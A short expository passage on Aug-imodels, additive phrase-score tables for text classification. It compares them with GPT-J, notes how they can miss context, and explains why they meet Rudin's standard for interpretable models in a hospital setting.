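Singh and colleagues reported that the additive version could outperform GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, on text classification while using about 10,000 times fewer weights. GPT-J dates from 2021 and is much weaker than current models, so this doesn't show that the table would match today's best black box. Adding up phrases can also miss context. In "my father had chest pain last year, but I only need a repeat prescription", the table still gives "chest pain" its usual 3 points.

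Aug-imodels come closest of all these models to Rudin's standard. The finished model is the table, so there is no separate explanation that could be inaccurate, and she doesn't object to using a black box during development. The table may be too long to read in full, but each decision depends only on the phrases in one message. The hospital could delete a phrase that shouldn't count, such as the name of a neighbourhood, and know exactly which scores would change.
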